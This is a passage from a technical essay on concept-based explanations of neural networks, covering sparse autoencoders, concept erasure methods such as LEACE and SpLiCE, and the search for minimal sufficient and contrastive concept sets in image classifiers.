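and training minimises $\|a - \hat{a}\|_2^2 + \lambda \sum_i z_i$. The first term rewards accurate reconstruction, and the second penalises the use of many concepts at once. Each column of $W_d$ is a candidate concept vector, and $z_i$ is the strength of candidate $i$. The list $z$ is usually much longer than $a$, so the model can have more concepts than its representation has dimensions. Training needs a great many activations but no labels. Afterwards a person, or another language model, looks at the inputs with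 the highest $z_i$ and suggests a name.

The penalty doesn't always favour the concepts a person would choose. Suppose a model represents wheels and cargo beds by two perpendicular directions of length one, and cargo beds never appear without wheels. With a separate vector for each, a picture of a pickup needs one unit of both, so the penalty is 2. With one vector for "wheels" and another for "wheels and cargo bed together", the picture needs only the combined vector, and the penalty is $\sqrt{2}$, or about 1.41. Reconstruction is perfect either way, so training will favour the combined vector. An investigator then won't find a vector for "cargo bed" alone, although the model represents it separately.

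Two training runs on the same data can also return different concepts, because training starts from random numbers and many lists of vectors reconstruct the activations about equally well. The investigator chooses the length of the list, and a longer list may split one concept into several. An explanation that uses these concepts therefore depends on the training run. An investigator can train several autoencoders and keep the vectors that recur. This reduces the effect of the random start, but not of any bias built into the penalty, which would reappear in every run.

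### Searching for concepts that affect the output

Concepts discovered in language models can also mislead, because words that occur together produce activations that occur together. *Explaining Language Model Predictions with High-Impact Concepts* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a review that calls a film "a hot mess". A method that looks only for recurring patterns might put "hot" under a weather concept and present weather as a reason for the negative verdict, even though removing that concept would leave the verdict unchanged.

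Their method, HI-Concept, makes influence on the output part of the search. It learns a small number of concept vectors (ten in the experiments) and measures each one's presence by its dot product with the model's representation, setting low values to zero. A small network $g$ then tries to rebuild the representation from these ten numbers alone. Training combines four aims:

1. The rebuilt representation should lead the model's head to the original prediction.
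2. It should also be close to the original representation.
3. The concept vectors should differ from one another and resemble the representations of actual inputs.
4. Setting a concept to zero should change the output as much as possible.

An earlier method, ConceptSHAP, already had the first and third aims. Zhao and colleagues introduce the second and the fourth, and it is the fourth that rewards influence on the output. With $p(x)$ for the concept values of input $x$ and $\psi$ for the head, it adds this term to the quantity that training minimises:

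$$L_{\text{cau}} = -\sum_{c_i \in S}\sum_{x} \Big| \psi\big(g(p(x) \mid c_i = 0)\big) - \psi\big(g(p(x))\big) \Big|$$

where $S$ is a random selection of concepts. The minus sign means that a larger effect gives a lower loss. To show what a vector stands for, HI-Concept lists the words that match it most strongly across the dataset and highlights the relevant words in each text. It leaves the reader to name the cluster, so "acting" or "directing" is again a human reading.

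Zhao and colleagues tested the method on film reviews and news articles with several language models, including BERT and the 7-billion-parameter Llama. They mainly measured how much less often the rebuilt representations led to the original prediction when one concept was left out. On film reviews with BERT, the rate fell by an average of 9 percentage points, compared with 4 for the best alternative method. With Llama, it fell by 29 points, compared with less than 2.

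The Llama comparison overstates HI-Concept's advantage. Three of the four alternatives reproduced Llama's predictions on the reviews about 20% of the time or less, so removing a concept could not lower their accuracy much. The fourth, a standard statistical technique called principal component analysis, reproduced 95% of the predictions, more than HI-Concept's 88%, but removing any one of its components had almost no effect. Patterns can therefore describe Llama's activations well without individually having much effect on the result.

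It is less clear how much of the difference concerns Llama itself. HI-Concept trains $g$ and the concept vectors so that removing each concept has an effect, and the test uses the same $g$ to measure that effect. Ten concepts with no redundancy would do well on this test even if the original model had plenty of redundant evidence, as the OR model for pickups does. Zhao and colleagues ran one check where they knew the true concepts, using a network trained on artificial images with deliberately correlated concepts. Removing one of HI-Concept's concepts led to a drop of 7 to 12 points, compared with 4 to 6 for ConceptSHAP. This supports the claim that the search favours influential concepts over merely correlated ones, at least in a small network.

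All of these methods require access to activations, which closed language models don't provide, so investigators have to take concepts from the text itself, as Liu and colleagues do with topics. These concepts already have names, but the investigator learns nothing about how the model represents them.

### Names without concepts, concepts without names

A linear classifier will return a vector for any two sets of images, and CLIP will return a similarity for any word, even when the model being explained has no such concept. TCAV's comparison with random vectors filters out some of these absent concepts, but the melanoma vectors had plausible scores and still didn't represent the concepts they were labeled with. If an absent concept gets into the vocabulary, its vector will probably reflect whatever correlates with it, so the "grass" in a sufficient set may actually be "cow".

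Discovered concepts avoid this problem because they come from the model's own activations, but an explanation like "concept 17 was enough for this prediction" is of little use to a reader. Naming concept 17 brings the problem back, because a person or CLIP will nearly always find a word that roughly fits. Discovery is therefore better suited to finding what a vocabulary lacks, and named concepts to explanations that people will act on. An investigator can combine them by starting with a named vocabulary, measuring how much of the model's output it leaves unexplained, and searching the remainder for patterns worth naming. Example images may be the most accurate explanation available for some of those patterns, because people may have no word for them.

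## What it means to remove or change a concept

An investigator who has found a vector for "wheels" can ask what the model would have done without wheels. Every form of explanation beyond attribution relies on this kind of intervention, in which the investigator changes a concept, runs the model again and compares the outputs. They can edit the input by making a new picture or text without the concept, usually with a generative model that paints over the wheels or rewrites the review. Or they can edit the representation by leaving the input unchanged and altering the vector that the encoder passes to the head.

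Changing a concept to see its effect follows the same logic as a hiring experiment that Shukla (2025) describes in *Understanding and evaluating computer vision models through the lens of counterfactuals*. Faculty members received identical résumés for a lab manager job, except that the applicant's name was "John" on some and "Jennifer" on others, and they were significantly more likely to favour John. Since nothing else differed, the name must have made the difference. Wheels in an image are harder than names to change without altering anything else, and this causes most of the difficulty in what follows.

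### The orthogonal solution

Canizales and colleagues define ideal erasure as an edit that reduces one concept's strength to zero and leaves the strength of every other concept in the vocabulary unchanged. Projection, the obvious method, subtracts the part of the representation that points along the concept vector, so it also changes the strength of any other concept whose vector partly points the same way. For example, take a representation $z = (1, 1)$ and two concept vectors of length one, (1, 0) for "wheels" and (0.6, 0.8) for "cargo bed". Measured by dot product, wheels have a strength of 1 and the cargo bed 1.4. Subtracting one unit of the wheels vector gives (0, 1), which reduces wheels to zero but also lowers the cargo bed to 0.8.

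The orthogonal solution, which Canizales and colleagues propose, compensates for the overlap:

$$r = z - C\,G^{+}(C^{\top}z - t), \qquad G = C^{\top}C$$

Here $r$ is the edited representation. The columns of the matrix $C$ are the concept vectors, so $C^{\top}z$ lists the current strengths. The list $t$ gives the target strengths, which are zero for an erased concept and the current value for any other. $G$ contains the dot products between concept vectors, which measure how much they overlap. $G^{+}$ is its pseudoinverse, which equals the ordinary inverse unless some concept vector is a weighted sum of others.

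The formula gives the smallest edit that meets the targets. This edit is a linear combination of the concept vectors, so $r = z - C\lambda$ for some list of amounts $\lambda$. Substituting this into the requirement $C^{\top}r = t$ gives $G\lambda = C^{\top}z - t$. Solving for $\lambda$ and substituting it back into $r$ gives the formula. In the example, $\lambda$ is (1.5625, −0.9375), so the edit subtracts 1.5625 times the wheels vector and adds 0.9375 times the cargo-bed vector. The result is (0, 1.75), with wheels at 0 and the cargo bed still at 1.4.

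Compensation makes the edit larger. Projection moved the representation by a distance of 1, while the orthogonal solution moved it by 1.25. For two concept vectors with cosine similarity $\rho$, the distance is the erased strength divided by $\sqrt{1-\rho^2}$, or 2.3 times the strength at a similarity of 0.9 and about 7 times at 0.99. This is a good reason to drop near-duplicates from a vocabulary. If the vocabulary has more concepts than the representation has dimensions, there may be no vector that meets all the targets, and the formula then returns a compromise.

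Another problem is that Canizales and colleagues define strength as cosine similarity, which ignores length, while their formula preserves dot products. The edit lowers the cargo bed's cosine similarity from 0.99 to 0.8. Plain projection also lowers it to 0.8, because the two resulting vectors, (0, 1) and (0, 1.75), point in the same direction. A head that compares only directions, as CLIP's does when used as a classifier, would give the same output for both edits. In a representation with hundreds of dimensions, an edit could preserve cosine similarity better, but preserving the dot product still doesn't guarantee this.

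### Leaving no linear trace

LEACE, short for least-squares concept erasure, starts from labelled examples instead of concept vectors. Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) aim to edit representations so that no linear classifier can predict the concept from them better than by making the same guess every time. They prove that an edit achieves this exactly when the examples with the concept and those without it have the same average representation afterward. A linear classifier's average score for a group equals its score at the group's average, so if the averages coincide, its average score is the same for both groups.

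Many edits would make the averages coincide. LEACE is the one that changes the representations least, among edits that consist of a linear map plus a constant:

$$r = z - S^{+} P\, S\,(z - \mu)$$

The edit subtracts the average representation $\mu$, then applies $S$, which rescales the space so that the data vary equally in every direction. $P$ keeps only the part that varies with the concept labels, and $S^{+}$ undoes the rescaling. The edit then subtracts the result from the original representation.

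LEACE sets a concept to its average level, which is different from making it absent. Suppose the best linear readout for "wheels" gives 1 for photographs with wheels and 0 for the others, and 30% of the photographs have wheels. LEACE sets the readout to 0.3 for all of them, so it adds a little of the concept to a photograph of a ship without wheels. The orthogonal solution does something similar in CLIP's centred space, where an average image has a concept strength of roughly zero.

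Removing every linear trace can also damage a neighbouring concept. Imagine a representation with one number for "truck" and one for "wheels", each 1 or 0, and 100 photographs divided as below. If LEACE only set the wheels number to its average, a classifier could still guess wheels from the truck number. So it shifts the truck number as well:

| Photographs | Number of photographs | Truck number before | Truck number after |
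|---|---|---|---|
| Truck, wheels visible | 40 | 1 | 0.7 |
| Truck, no wheels visible | 10 | 1 | 1.3 |
| No truck, wheels visible | 10 | 0 | −0.3 |
| Neither | 40 | 0 | 0.3 |

The average is now 0.5 both with and without wheels, as LEACE guarantees. But if we know that a photograph shows a truck, we can now tell with certainty whether it has visible wheels, from a number that used to carry no such information. A head that uses only the truck number, and requires it to be at least 0.8, will also stop recognising trucks with wheels, although it never used information about wheels.

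*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves that when two yes-or-no concepts are associated, no edit can remove the linear trace of one both overall and within each group defined by the other without also destroying the linear signal for the other. In tests on 85 pairs of facial attributes, traces of the erased attribute remained within groups for all four vision models. In chest X-rays, LEACE left the presence of a chest tube detectable among patients with the same diagnosis. The paper is concerned with privacy and offers a variant that erases within each group, which recovers most of the accuracy that a linear classifier of the diagnosis loses under LEACE. An investigator who wants to explain a prediction must also choose between erasing a concept overall and erasing it within groups, and would probably do better with the variant if the concept and the predicted class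 are associated in the data.

### Rebuilding the vector from a list

SpLiCE takes the representation apart and puts it back together without the unwanted concept. Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting CLIP with Sparse Linear Concept Embeddings (SpLiCE)*, use a vocabulary of 10,000 words and 5,000 two-word phrases that are common in image captions. For each image, they look for a short list of weights $w$, none of them negative, whose weighted sum of concept vectors comes close to the image's representation:

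$$\min_{w \ge 0}\ \|Cw - z\|_2^2 + 2\lambda\|w\|_1$$

The second term penalises large weights. Here $\lambda$ is a single number, set so that 5 to 20 concepts remain. To erase a concept, the investigator sets its weight to zero and adds up the rest.

On a collection of celebrity portraits, Bhalla and colleagues erased "glasses" or "eyewear" in this way. Accuracy at identifying who wore glasses fell from 88% to 69%, while accuracy on gender fell only from 97% to 96%. The edit may still have left much of the information about glasses in place, because the 15,000 entries include other words, such as "sunglasses", that could carry part of it.

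The two-vector example shows why. Without the penalty, (1, 1) is 0.25 times the wheels vector plus 1.25 times the cargo-bed vector. Removing the wheels term leaves (0.75, 1), which still has a large component along the wheels vector.

| Edit | Result | Strength of "wheels" | Strength of "cargo bed" |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 1) | 1 | 1.4 |
| Projection | (0, 1) | 0 | 0.8 |
| Orthogonal solution | (0, 1.75) | 0 | 1.4 |
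| SpLiCE | (0.75, 1) | 0.75 | 1.25 |

The methods differ in how they handle the overlap between the "wheels" and "cargo bed" vectors when removing "wheels". Projection removes the overlap as part of "wheels", while SpLiCE keeps it as part of "cargo bed". The orthogonal solution removes it and then strengthens "cargo bed" to compensate. Which treatment is right depends on why the vectors overlap, which can't be determined from their geometry. If the model's concept of a cargo bed includes the wheels underneath, there is a case for keeping the overlap, as SpLiCE does. If the vectors overlap only because wheels and cargo beds usually appear in the same photographs, SpLiCE has only partly removed "wheels".

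### From a changed output to a used concept

Suppose an investigator erases "wheels" and the prediction changes from "truck" to "ship". They will want to conclude that the model used wheels. The inference needs more than the changed output:

1. The vector, or the set of labels, stands for wheels and nothing else.
2. The edit removes wheels and leaves the rest of the representation intact.
3. The head treats the edited vector as it treats the vectors of real images.
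4. The output changed.
5. So the model used wheels.

Only the fourth line is an observation. The first line is often false, as it was for the entangled vectors for "red" and "triangle". LEACE has the same problem if the labelled concept is correlated with another in the data.

The premise that removing a concept leaves the rest intact has the best evidence against it. Belrose and colleagues erased part of speech (whether a word is a noun, a verb and so on) from every layer of several language models. The 7-billion-parameter Llama had an error of 0.69 bits per byte of text before the edit, and erasing random directions left it at 0.69. Erasing part of speech with LEACE raised the error to 1.73, and an older method called SAL raised it to 3.24. Both methods are meant to remove the linear trace of the same concept, so most of the difference is presumably damage to other information. If the researchers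 had used only SAL, they would have estimated the effect of part of speech at 2.55 bits per byte, instead of the 1.04 they got with LEACE.

Removing other information along with a concept can also make the wrong part of the model seem to rely on that concept most. A third method, INLP, removed 360 dimensions from BERT to erase part of speech, but a classifier could still detect some part-of-speech information. LEACE needed to remove only 17 dimensions. With INLP, BERT seemed to rely on part of speech most at layer 6, but with LEACE the largest drop came at layer 11.

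Belrose and colleagues use the random erasure as their control, which rules out the possibility that any edit of that size would ruin the model. The control is weak, though, because most random directions miss whatever the model relies on. Erasing a different, real concept of similar strength would be a stricter test. The underlying trade-off, described in *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024), is that a more powerful edit may remove a concept more thoroughly but makes it harder to tell whether the lost concept or the damage to the model changed the output.

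An edit can also be too weak to remove a concept. When Canizales and colleagues erased "horns" in CLIP's space and mapped the result back, horns were still about 64% as strong as just before the edit, measured with a separately trained concept vector, in all three models they checked. If the prediction doesn't change after an edit like that, it is poor evidence that the concept didn't matter, because the model may have used it all along.

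SpLiCE had a more basic problem on VGG19. The predictions often changed when Canizales and colleagues rebuilt the vector with nothing erased, so they had to drop the method for that model. Bhalla and colleagues had already found that the rebuilt vectors are not very similar to the originals, even though CLIP could classify many images from them about as well. They suspect that the short list of concepts keeps what captions describe and discards everything else. VGG19's predictions evidently depended on some of what was discarded. Anyone who had erased "wheels" and seen the label change would have wrongly attributed the change to the wheels, so every experiment with this method should include a run with nothing erased. Comparing the erased version with the rebuilt one instead of the original avoids this error, but it explains the rebuilt vector's prediction, which may not be the one the investigator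 set out to explain.

*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) reports that many types of intervention often produce internal states unlike any the network computes naturally. This divergence can be harmless or pernicious, depending on how the network responds to states like the edited one. For example, if a head was trained on photographs in which the number for wheels was always close to 0 or 1, nothing in its training determined how it responds to 0.3.

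A linear head is fairly safe here because it applies the same weighted sum everywhere, so the change in a class's score is just the weights times the edit. Canizales and colleagues divide VGG19 just before its final linear layer, so the trouble with SpLiCE there probably came from lost information rather than an unusual response from the head. This reasoning doesn't apply when several nonlinear layers follow the edit. The size of the edit also matters. Testing whether a few concepts are contrastive requires erasing only those concepts, but testing whether "harbour" alone is sufficient requires erasing every other concept in the vocabulary. Claims of sufficiency therefore depend more on how the head responds to unnatural vectors.

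### Removing a beard or showing a bare chin

*How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (2024) distinguishes concept removal, after which the representation should contain no information about the concept, from a counterfactual intervention, after which it should encode a different value. It scores both on completeness, which is how fully the edit achieved the intended result, and selectivity, which is how well it preserved other properties. For example, after a complete removal of the beard concept, a classifier should give equal probability to "beard" and "no beard", whereas after a complete change from "beard" to "no beard", it should assign all probability to "no beard".

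The difference can decide what an explanation contains. Imagine a model that guesses whether a man is over 30 by computing

$$\text{score} = 1 + 2 \times \text{beard} - 2 \times \text{bare chin}$$

and answers "over 30" when the score is positive. A bearded man scores 3. With the beard erased and nothing in its place, he scores 1 and is still over 30. With a bare chin he scores −1. So "beard" would not be a contrastive concept set for this photograph, yet "a bare chin instead of a beard" is a correct counterfactual concept change. Neither result is a mistake. A reader who took the first to mean that shaving would make no difference would be wrong.

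*MidSteer* (2026), a framework for steering generative models, gives the distinction a mathematical form. Erasure makes the covariance between the representation and the concept zero, while switching reverses its sign. In the simplest case, where the data are centred and vary equally in all directions, erasing "wheels" takes (1, 1) to (0, 1) and switching takes it to (−1, 1). (In the same case, LEACE reduces to plain projection.)

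Switching suits concepts that have opposites, and few do. Bhalla and colleagues point out that "tiger" has no opposite in the way that "day" has "night". They also found that even antonyms are not each other's negatives in CLIP's space, so reversing the "beard" vector is unlikely to give the vector for a bare chin. Erasing the old concept and then adding the new one's own vector is safer, but it introduces a second vector that may not represent the concept it is labelled with.

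### Editing the input

Editing the photograph instead removes many of these worries, because it uses no concept vector that could be entangled and the model's own encoder computes the new representation. This method also works on models that can only be queried.

Removing a concept from a picture nearly always means replacing it, because something has to appear where the beard was, and the generative model chooses the replacement. It may also give the man smoother skin, and the age model may respond to the skin. Removing a concept from text is easier, because a review's sentence about the service can be deleted, though this also makes the review shorter. Like an edited vector, an edited photograph can also be an unnatural input, such as a truck without wheels, even when the generative model renders it well.

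These faults are at least visible, because a person can look at the new photograph and see whether the beard has gone and what else has changed, which nobody can do with 512 numbers. Liu and colleagues also measure how accurate their edits are. Some side effects may even be wanted. Whether a man should look younger without his beard, for example, depends on which concepts cause which others.

Editing the input and editing the representation can give different results even when both edits are done correctly. Suppose the encoder has learned to infer wheels from a truck's cab, and the head relies on "wheels". Painting the wheels out of the photograph doesn't change the prediction, because the encoder still represents wheels when the cab is visible. Erasing "wheels" from the representation does change the prediction. The head therefore uses the concept, even though the model's output doesn't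 depend on whether the photograph shows any wheels.

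## Minimal concept sets that keep or change a prediction

An investigator who can erase one concept from a representation can also erase several at once and see which combinations change the prediction. Three concepts allow eight combinations, but 300 allow about $10^{90}$, so the hard part is finding the informative ones without trying them all. Most of the methods for doing this come from formal logic, where researchers developed them for models that take a list of features, such as a loan applicant's age and income.

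### From features to concepts

Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues (2020), in *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations*, define sufficient and contrastive sets for features. If a model $M$ assigns the class $k$ to an input $v$, an abductive explanation is a minimal set $X$ of features that guarantees the class, whatever values the other features take:

$$\forall x:\ (x_j = v_j \text{ for all } j \in X) \rightarrow M(x) = k$$

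A minimal set need not be the smallest set that keeps or changes the prediction. The same input can have one minimal set with a single feature and another with six.

Canizales and colleagues keep this form for sufficient concept sets, but replace $M(x)$ with $F(b)$, the head's prediction after the erasures marked in $b$. They adapt contrastive explanations in the same way. The adapted definitions are less general, because a feature can take any value in its range, while a concept can only be kept at its current strength or erased. A sufficient concept set therefore guarantees only that erasing other concepts won't change the prediction. Even if "harbour" is sufficient for "ship", adding an aeroplane to the picture might change the prediction.

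### Testing a set with a single forward pass

Directly confirming that ten out of 300 concepts are sufficient requires testing every way of erasing the other 290, which takes $2^{290}$ tests. Logic researchers avoid this by translating the model into formulas and checking sufficiency with a solver, a program that searches for proofs and counterexamples. For tree-based classifiers on six data sets, Ignatiev and colleagues found every minimal set of both kinds, those that keep a prediction and those that change it, in an average of 0.1 to 17 seconds per case. However, solvers don't work well on large neural networks.

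Canizales and colleagues instead assume that the head is monotonic, meaning that restoring an erased concept never turns the model away from its original prediction. For every image, every string $b$ and every concept $j$,

$$F(b) = k \ \rightarrow\ F(b[j \mapsto 1]) = k$$

where $b[j \mapsto 1]$ is the same string with concept $j$ restored. One forward pass is then enough. Suppose the model still predicts $k$ when the investigator keeps only the ten concepts. Any other combination that includes those ten can be reached by restoring concepts one at a time, and no restoration changes the prediction, so all $2^{290}$ combinations give $k$. To test a contrastive set, the investigator erases all of it, keeps everything else and checks whether the prediction changes.

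*Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification* (2025) calls monotonicity the most important assumption behind the computability of logic-based explanations. It defines a classifier as monotonic if raising feature values never moves its output down a ranking of the classes. The claim about computability seems too strong, since a solver can handle tree-based classifiers that aren't monotonic, but a method without a solver does need some assumption of this kind.

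The monotonicity assumption fails when a picture contains evidence for another class. Suppose a head outputs "ship" when its score is above zero, and harbour adds 2, sea adds 2 and bridge subtracts 3. The complete picture scores 1, and harbour alone scores 2, so harbour passes the single test. But harbour and bridge together score −1, so harbour is not sufficient. Most photographs contain something that counts against their class, which makes exact monotonicity unlikely.

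Canizales and colleagues measured how often a concept set keeps the prediction unchanged when other concepts are added back. They took the 50 sets that applied to the most images in a group and tested each on five images. They started with only the set's concepts in place, then restored ten other random concepts one by one and checked the prediction after each step. The prediction stayed the same in 52.5% to 99.1% of these checks, depending on the group. The average was about 78% over the eight groups that had enough images. They conclude that the sets are sufficient in a probabilistic sense.

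That is a much weaker claim than the definition makes, because a single failed check shows that a set is not sufficient. The lowest figure is for images of rivers that a model mistook for cropland. There, 47.5% of the checks failed, so at least 47.5% of the tested set-image pairs must include a failure.

The assumption is unnecessary when the head is linear and the orthogonal solution is used, because each concept then adds a fixed amount to the difference between two classes' scores. The investigator can compute the worst case by keeping the proposed set, restoring every other concept that counts against the class and erasing every other one that favours it. In the ship example, harbour alone gets 2 − 3 = −1 and fails, while harbour and sea together get 4 − 3 = 1 and pass. With ten classes this takes nine sums, one for each rival class. The classifiers in the study seem to meet these conditions,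 so an exact test was probably possible.

### How each family of sets determines the other

Suppose a model outputs "pickup" exactly when a picture has a cargo bed and at least one of wheels or a road, and a particular picture has all three. The minimal sufficient sets are {bed, wheels} and {bed, road}. The minimal contrastive sets are {bed} and {wheels, road}, because the prediction changes if the picture loses the bed or loses both wheels and road, but not if it loses only wheels or only road.

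A hitting set for a family of sets shares at least one member with each of them. To hit both minimal contrastive sets, {bed} and {wheels, road}, a set needs the bed and either the wheels or the road. The minimal hitting sets are therefore {bed, wheels} and {bed, road}, which are the minimal sufficient sets. Conversely, the minimal hitting sets for {bed, wheels} and {bed, road} are {bed} and {wheels, road}, the original contrastive sets.

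Ignatiev and colleagues prove that this always holds, building on work on fault diagnosis from the 1980s. The argument has two steps:

1. A sufficient set and a contrastive set must overlap. If they did not, erasing concepts from the contrastive set would leave the whole sufficient set in place, and the prediction would have to both change and stay the same.
2. If a set hits every contrastive set, then the concepts outside it contain no contrastive set. No erasure among them can change the prediction, so the set is sufficient.

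The result applies to the question "why pickup and not something else?" but not to "why pickup and not ship?". If single-pass tests replace the full definitions, it holds only when the head is monotonic.

Finding a smallest hitting set is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case. Modern solvers can still find one in practice, and *Formally Explaining Neural Networks within Reactive Systems* (2023) reports that deriving the smallest sufficient sets from the contrastive sets is often faster than computing them directly.

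### Three ways to search

XpEnum, which Canizales and colleagues adapt from Ignatiev's group, uses the sufficient and contrastive sets it has already found to search for more. In each round, it picks a minimal hitting set of the known contrastive sets, avoiding any candidate that contains a known sufficient set. It keeps the candidate's concepts, erases the rest and runs the head. If the prediction stays the same, the candidate is sufficient; if it changes, the erased concepts form a contrastive set. The algorithm then shrinks the resulting set by trying to drop each concept in turn.

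On the pickup example, it could run as follows:

| Round | Concepts kept | Output | Set recorded after shrinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | not pickup | {wheels, road}, contrastive |
| 2 | wheels | not pickup | {bed}, contrastive |
| 3 | bed, wheels | pickup | {bed, wheels}, sufficient |
| 4 | bed, road | pickup | {bed, road}, sufficient |
| 5 | no candidate left | | |

In the first round there are no sets to hit, so the algorithm keeps no concepts and erases all three. Restoring only the bed does not bring back the output "pickup", so the algorithm removes the bed from the erased set. Restoring the wheels or the road as well would bring "pickup" back, so both stay in the set. The search ends in the fifth round, when every hitting set contains a known sufficient set. The run takes 13 forward passes, more than the eight needed to test every combination, so the method saves passes only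 with larger vocabularies.

NaiveEnum tries the empty set, then every single concept, then every pair, and so on, skipping any set that contains a set it has already found. The number of possible sets grows quickly with their size, and 300 concepts form 44,850 pairs and about 4.5 million triples. Canizales and colleagues stopped at pairs.

XpSatEnum starts from the results of another search and looks for explanations that images share. It pools the sets found for all images in a group and tests each set on the images for which it was not found. For example, if "taxi" was sufficient for one car image, the algorithm tests it on the other car images. If a set is larger than necessary for a new image, the algorithm shrinks it.

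### The study of five image classifiers

Canizales and colleagues used CLIP itself and two versions each of ResNet18 and VGG19 as classifiers. The images came from RIVAL10, which has ten classes of animals and objects, and EuroSAT, which has satellite images of ten kinds of land. The vocabularies held 150 concepts for CLIP, 300 for ResNet18 and 200 for VGG19. They explained groups of up to 700 images that a model classifies the same way, such as all the frogs it classifies correctly or all the lakes it classifies as pasture. They also recorded the sign of each concept's strength, so "flight" with a minus sign means that the representation points away from flight.

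The searches returned a lot of sets. These are average numbers per image, with the orthogonal solution as the erasure method:

| Group of images | Kind of set | XpEnum | XpSatEnum | NaiveEnum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cars recognised by ResNet18 | sufficient | 43 | 548 | 216 |
| | contrastive | 8 | 1,602 | 4 |
| Frogs recognised by CLIP | sufficient | 85 | 1,712 | 71 |
| | contrastive | 11 | 1,911 | 0.1 |
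| Lakes VGG19 mistook for pasture | sufficient | 195 | 10,234 | 4 |
| | contrastive | 52 | 665 | 465 |

A single image can have ten thousand explanations, too many to read, but a few sets recurred across many images. In most groups of images, ten or fewer sets were enough for every image to have at least one that applied to it. For the cars, "taxi" alone counted as sufficient in 86% of the images and "flight" with a minus sign in 88%. When the researchers randomly split a group in half, the most frequent sets were usually similar in both halves.

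The coverage result is less impressive for small groups than for the hundreds of cars. The published percentages for deer mistaken for cars are all multiples of 20%, and those for horses mistaken for cars are all multiples of one ninth, which suggests groups of about five and nine images. Ten sets could cover groups of that size even if no two images had anything in common.

Sets of one or two concepts applied to more images than longer sets. Canizales and colleagues infer from this that there is little need to look for long sets, and also use it to justify stopping NaiveEnum at pairs. But part of the pattern must come from the search itself, because NaiveEnum tests every short set on every image, while the other algorithms find only some of the long ones. A long set also has more signs that must match before it counts as the same explanation on another image.

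With the orthogonal solution or SpLiCE, XpEnum processed 700 images in five to ten minutes, less than a second per image. NaiveEnum took one and a half to two hours. XpSatEnum averaged five hours with the orthogonal solution and two with SpLiCE. LEACE was much slower because it requires a new calculation for each combination of erased concepts. XpEnum with LEACE often reached the ten-hour limit without finding a single sufficient set.

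Some of the most common sets make little sense. For satellite images of water that CLIP mistook for forest, one of the five most widely applicable sets was "smoke", "rat" and "duck". For ships, one such set was "boat", "sausage", "wreck" and "sea". The researchers used a language model, Gemini 3 Pro, to judge which concepts were relevant to each group, and they treat the irrelevant ones as a sign that the classifier relies on misleading correlations.

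This is hard to believe for "rat", since no satellite image shows one. More likely, the vector for "rat" responds to something else in the image, such as a colour or texture that people wouldn't call "rat". A bad map between two models can't be the cause, because the classifier here is CLIP and needs no map. The set may still point to something the classifier uses, but we can't tell what it is from the word "rat".

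The researchers also read subtle distinctions into some sets where a simpler reading is enough. One contrastive set for deer contained "rack" and, with a minus sign, "industrial". They suggest that the model separates antlers from storage racks. But the data set also has a truck class, and a representation that points away from "industrial" is evidence against a truck, whatever "rack" means.

### Reported sets that contradict each other

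Every sufficient set must overlap with every contrastive set, so the two lists can be checked against each other. Some of the published lists fail this check. With the orthogonal solution, "plate" alone counted as sufficient in 99% of the annual crop images that ResNet18 classified correctly, and "brown" alone counted as contrastive in 100%. If these figures are for the same images, they can't both be right. Erasing "brown" leaves "plate" in place, so the prediction should stay the same, but the 100% figure means that it changes.

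The result for "brown" comes directly from an experiment, whereas the result for "plate" depends on monotonicity, so the "plate" result is the one to reject. Like "brown", the concepts "box", "tennis" and "board" (with a minus sign) were each contrastive in all of these images. A truly sufficient set would have to contain all four concepts, and none of the most common sets does.

The lakes that VGG19 mistook for pasture show the same conflict. "Fog", "smoke", "comet" and "duck" together counted as sufficient in 96% of the images, and "sea" alone counted as contrastive in all of them. This group still had the best score in the monotonicity test, 99.1%. The test did not detect the conflict because it restored at most ten of the 200 concepts, leaving nearly all the others missing. Canizales and colleagues chose this range deliberately, arguing that with half the concepts restored, the representation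 would be so close to the original that the prediction would stay the same anyway. But for these lakes, erasing one concept from the complete representation changed the prediction.

A reported sufficient set therefore shows only that its concepts were enough to keep the prediction when the investigator erased every other concept in the vocabulary. It does not show that they would still be enough with some of those other concepts present.

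The claim that the sets are minimal has a similar weakness. For cropland that CLIP mistook for a highway, {solar, court} counted as a minimal contrastive set in 92% of the images and {solar} in 51%. Both must have counted as minimal in at least 43% of the images, but {solar, court} can't be minimal where {solar} is enough. Canizales and colleagues correctly prove that minimal contrastive sets don't depend on monotonicity, but their proof is about the definition, and XpEnum's shrinking step can stop before the set is minimal.

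Suppose wheels and bed each add 2 to a pickup score, sky subtracts 2, and the model predicts "pickup" when the score is above zero. The complete picture scores 2, and erasing either wheels or bed lowers the score to 0 and changes the prediction. The algorithm starts with all three concepts erased and tries to restore them in turn. Restoring only wheels gives 2, which brings back "pickup", so the algorithm keeps wheels in the erased set. It keeps bed for the same reason. Restoring sky gives −2, so it drops sky from the set. The algorithm stops at {wheels, bed}, although erasing either one is enough to change the prediction. A second pass over the remaining concepts would remove the extra one. NaiveEnum avoids the error because it tries smaller sets first.

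Dropping concepts one at a time reliably yields a minimal set only if adding concepts to a set never makes it lose the property being tested. The full definitions guarantee this, but single-pass tests don't. *Unifying Formal Explanations* (2026) reports that, at least for explanations of individual inputs, requiring a set to keep the prediction only with high probability doesn't guarantee this either.

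### When concepts back each other up

In the pickup example, erasing either the wheels or the road alone doesn't change the prediction, so an investigator who tested one concept at a time would conclude that only the bed matters. This is a case of overdetermination, in which more than one thing is enough to produce the same result. With the OR model, where wheels, cab or cargo bed is enough by itself, the same investigator would find no concept that matters.

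Single tests can find only the features that are contrastive on their own. Ignatiev and colleagues state that these are exactly the features that appear in every minimal sufficient set. If two sufficient sets share no features, no feature is contrastive on its own.

Redundant sets are also easy to miss when working by hand. In an example from the same paper, a decision tree predicts whether someone will read a text. The tree outputs "reads" for a short text if the thread is new or the author is known. The text in question is short, belongs to a new thread and has a known author. The paper identifies {short, new thread} by inspection as the only abductive explanation, but {short, known author} also guarantees "reads". The tree has the same structure as the pickup model, with the known author in place of the road.

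The three algorithms handle redundant concepts differently. Suppose any one of ten concepts is enough for a prediction. NaiveEnum finds all ten sufficient sets at once, but it finds no contrastive set, because it only tests sets of up to two concepts and the only contrastive set contains all ten. XpEnum finds that set in its first round, because it starts with every concept erased and then shrinks the erased set. With 300 concepts, this takes 301 forward passes.

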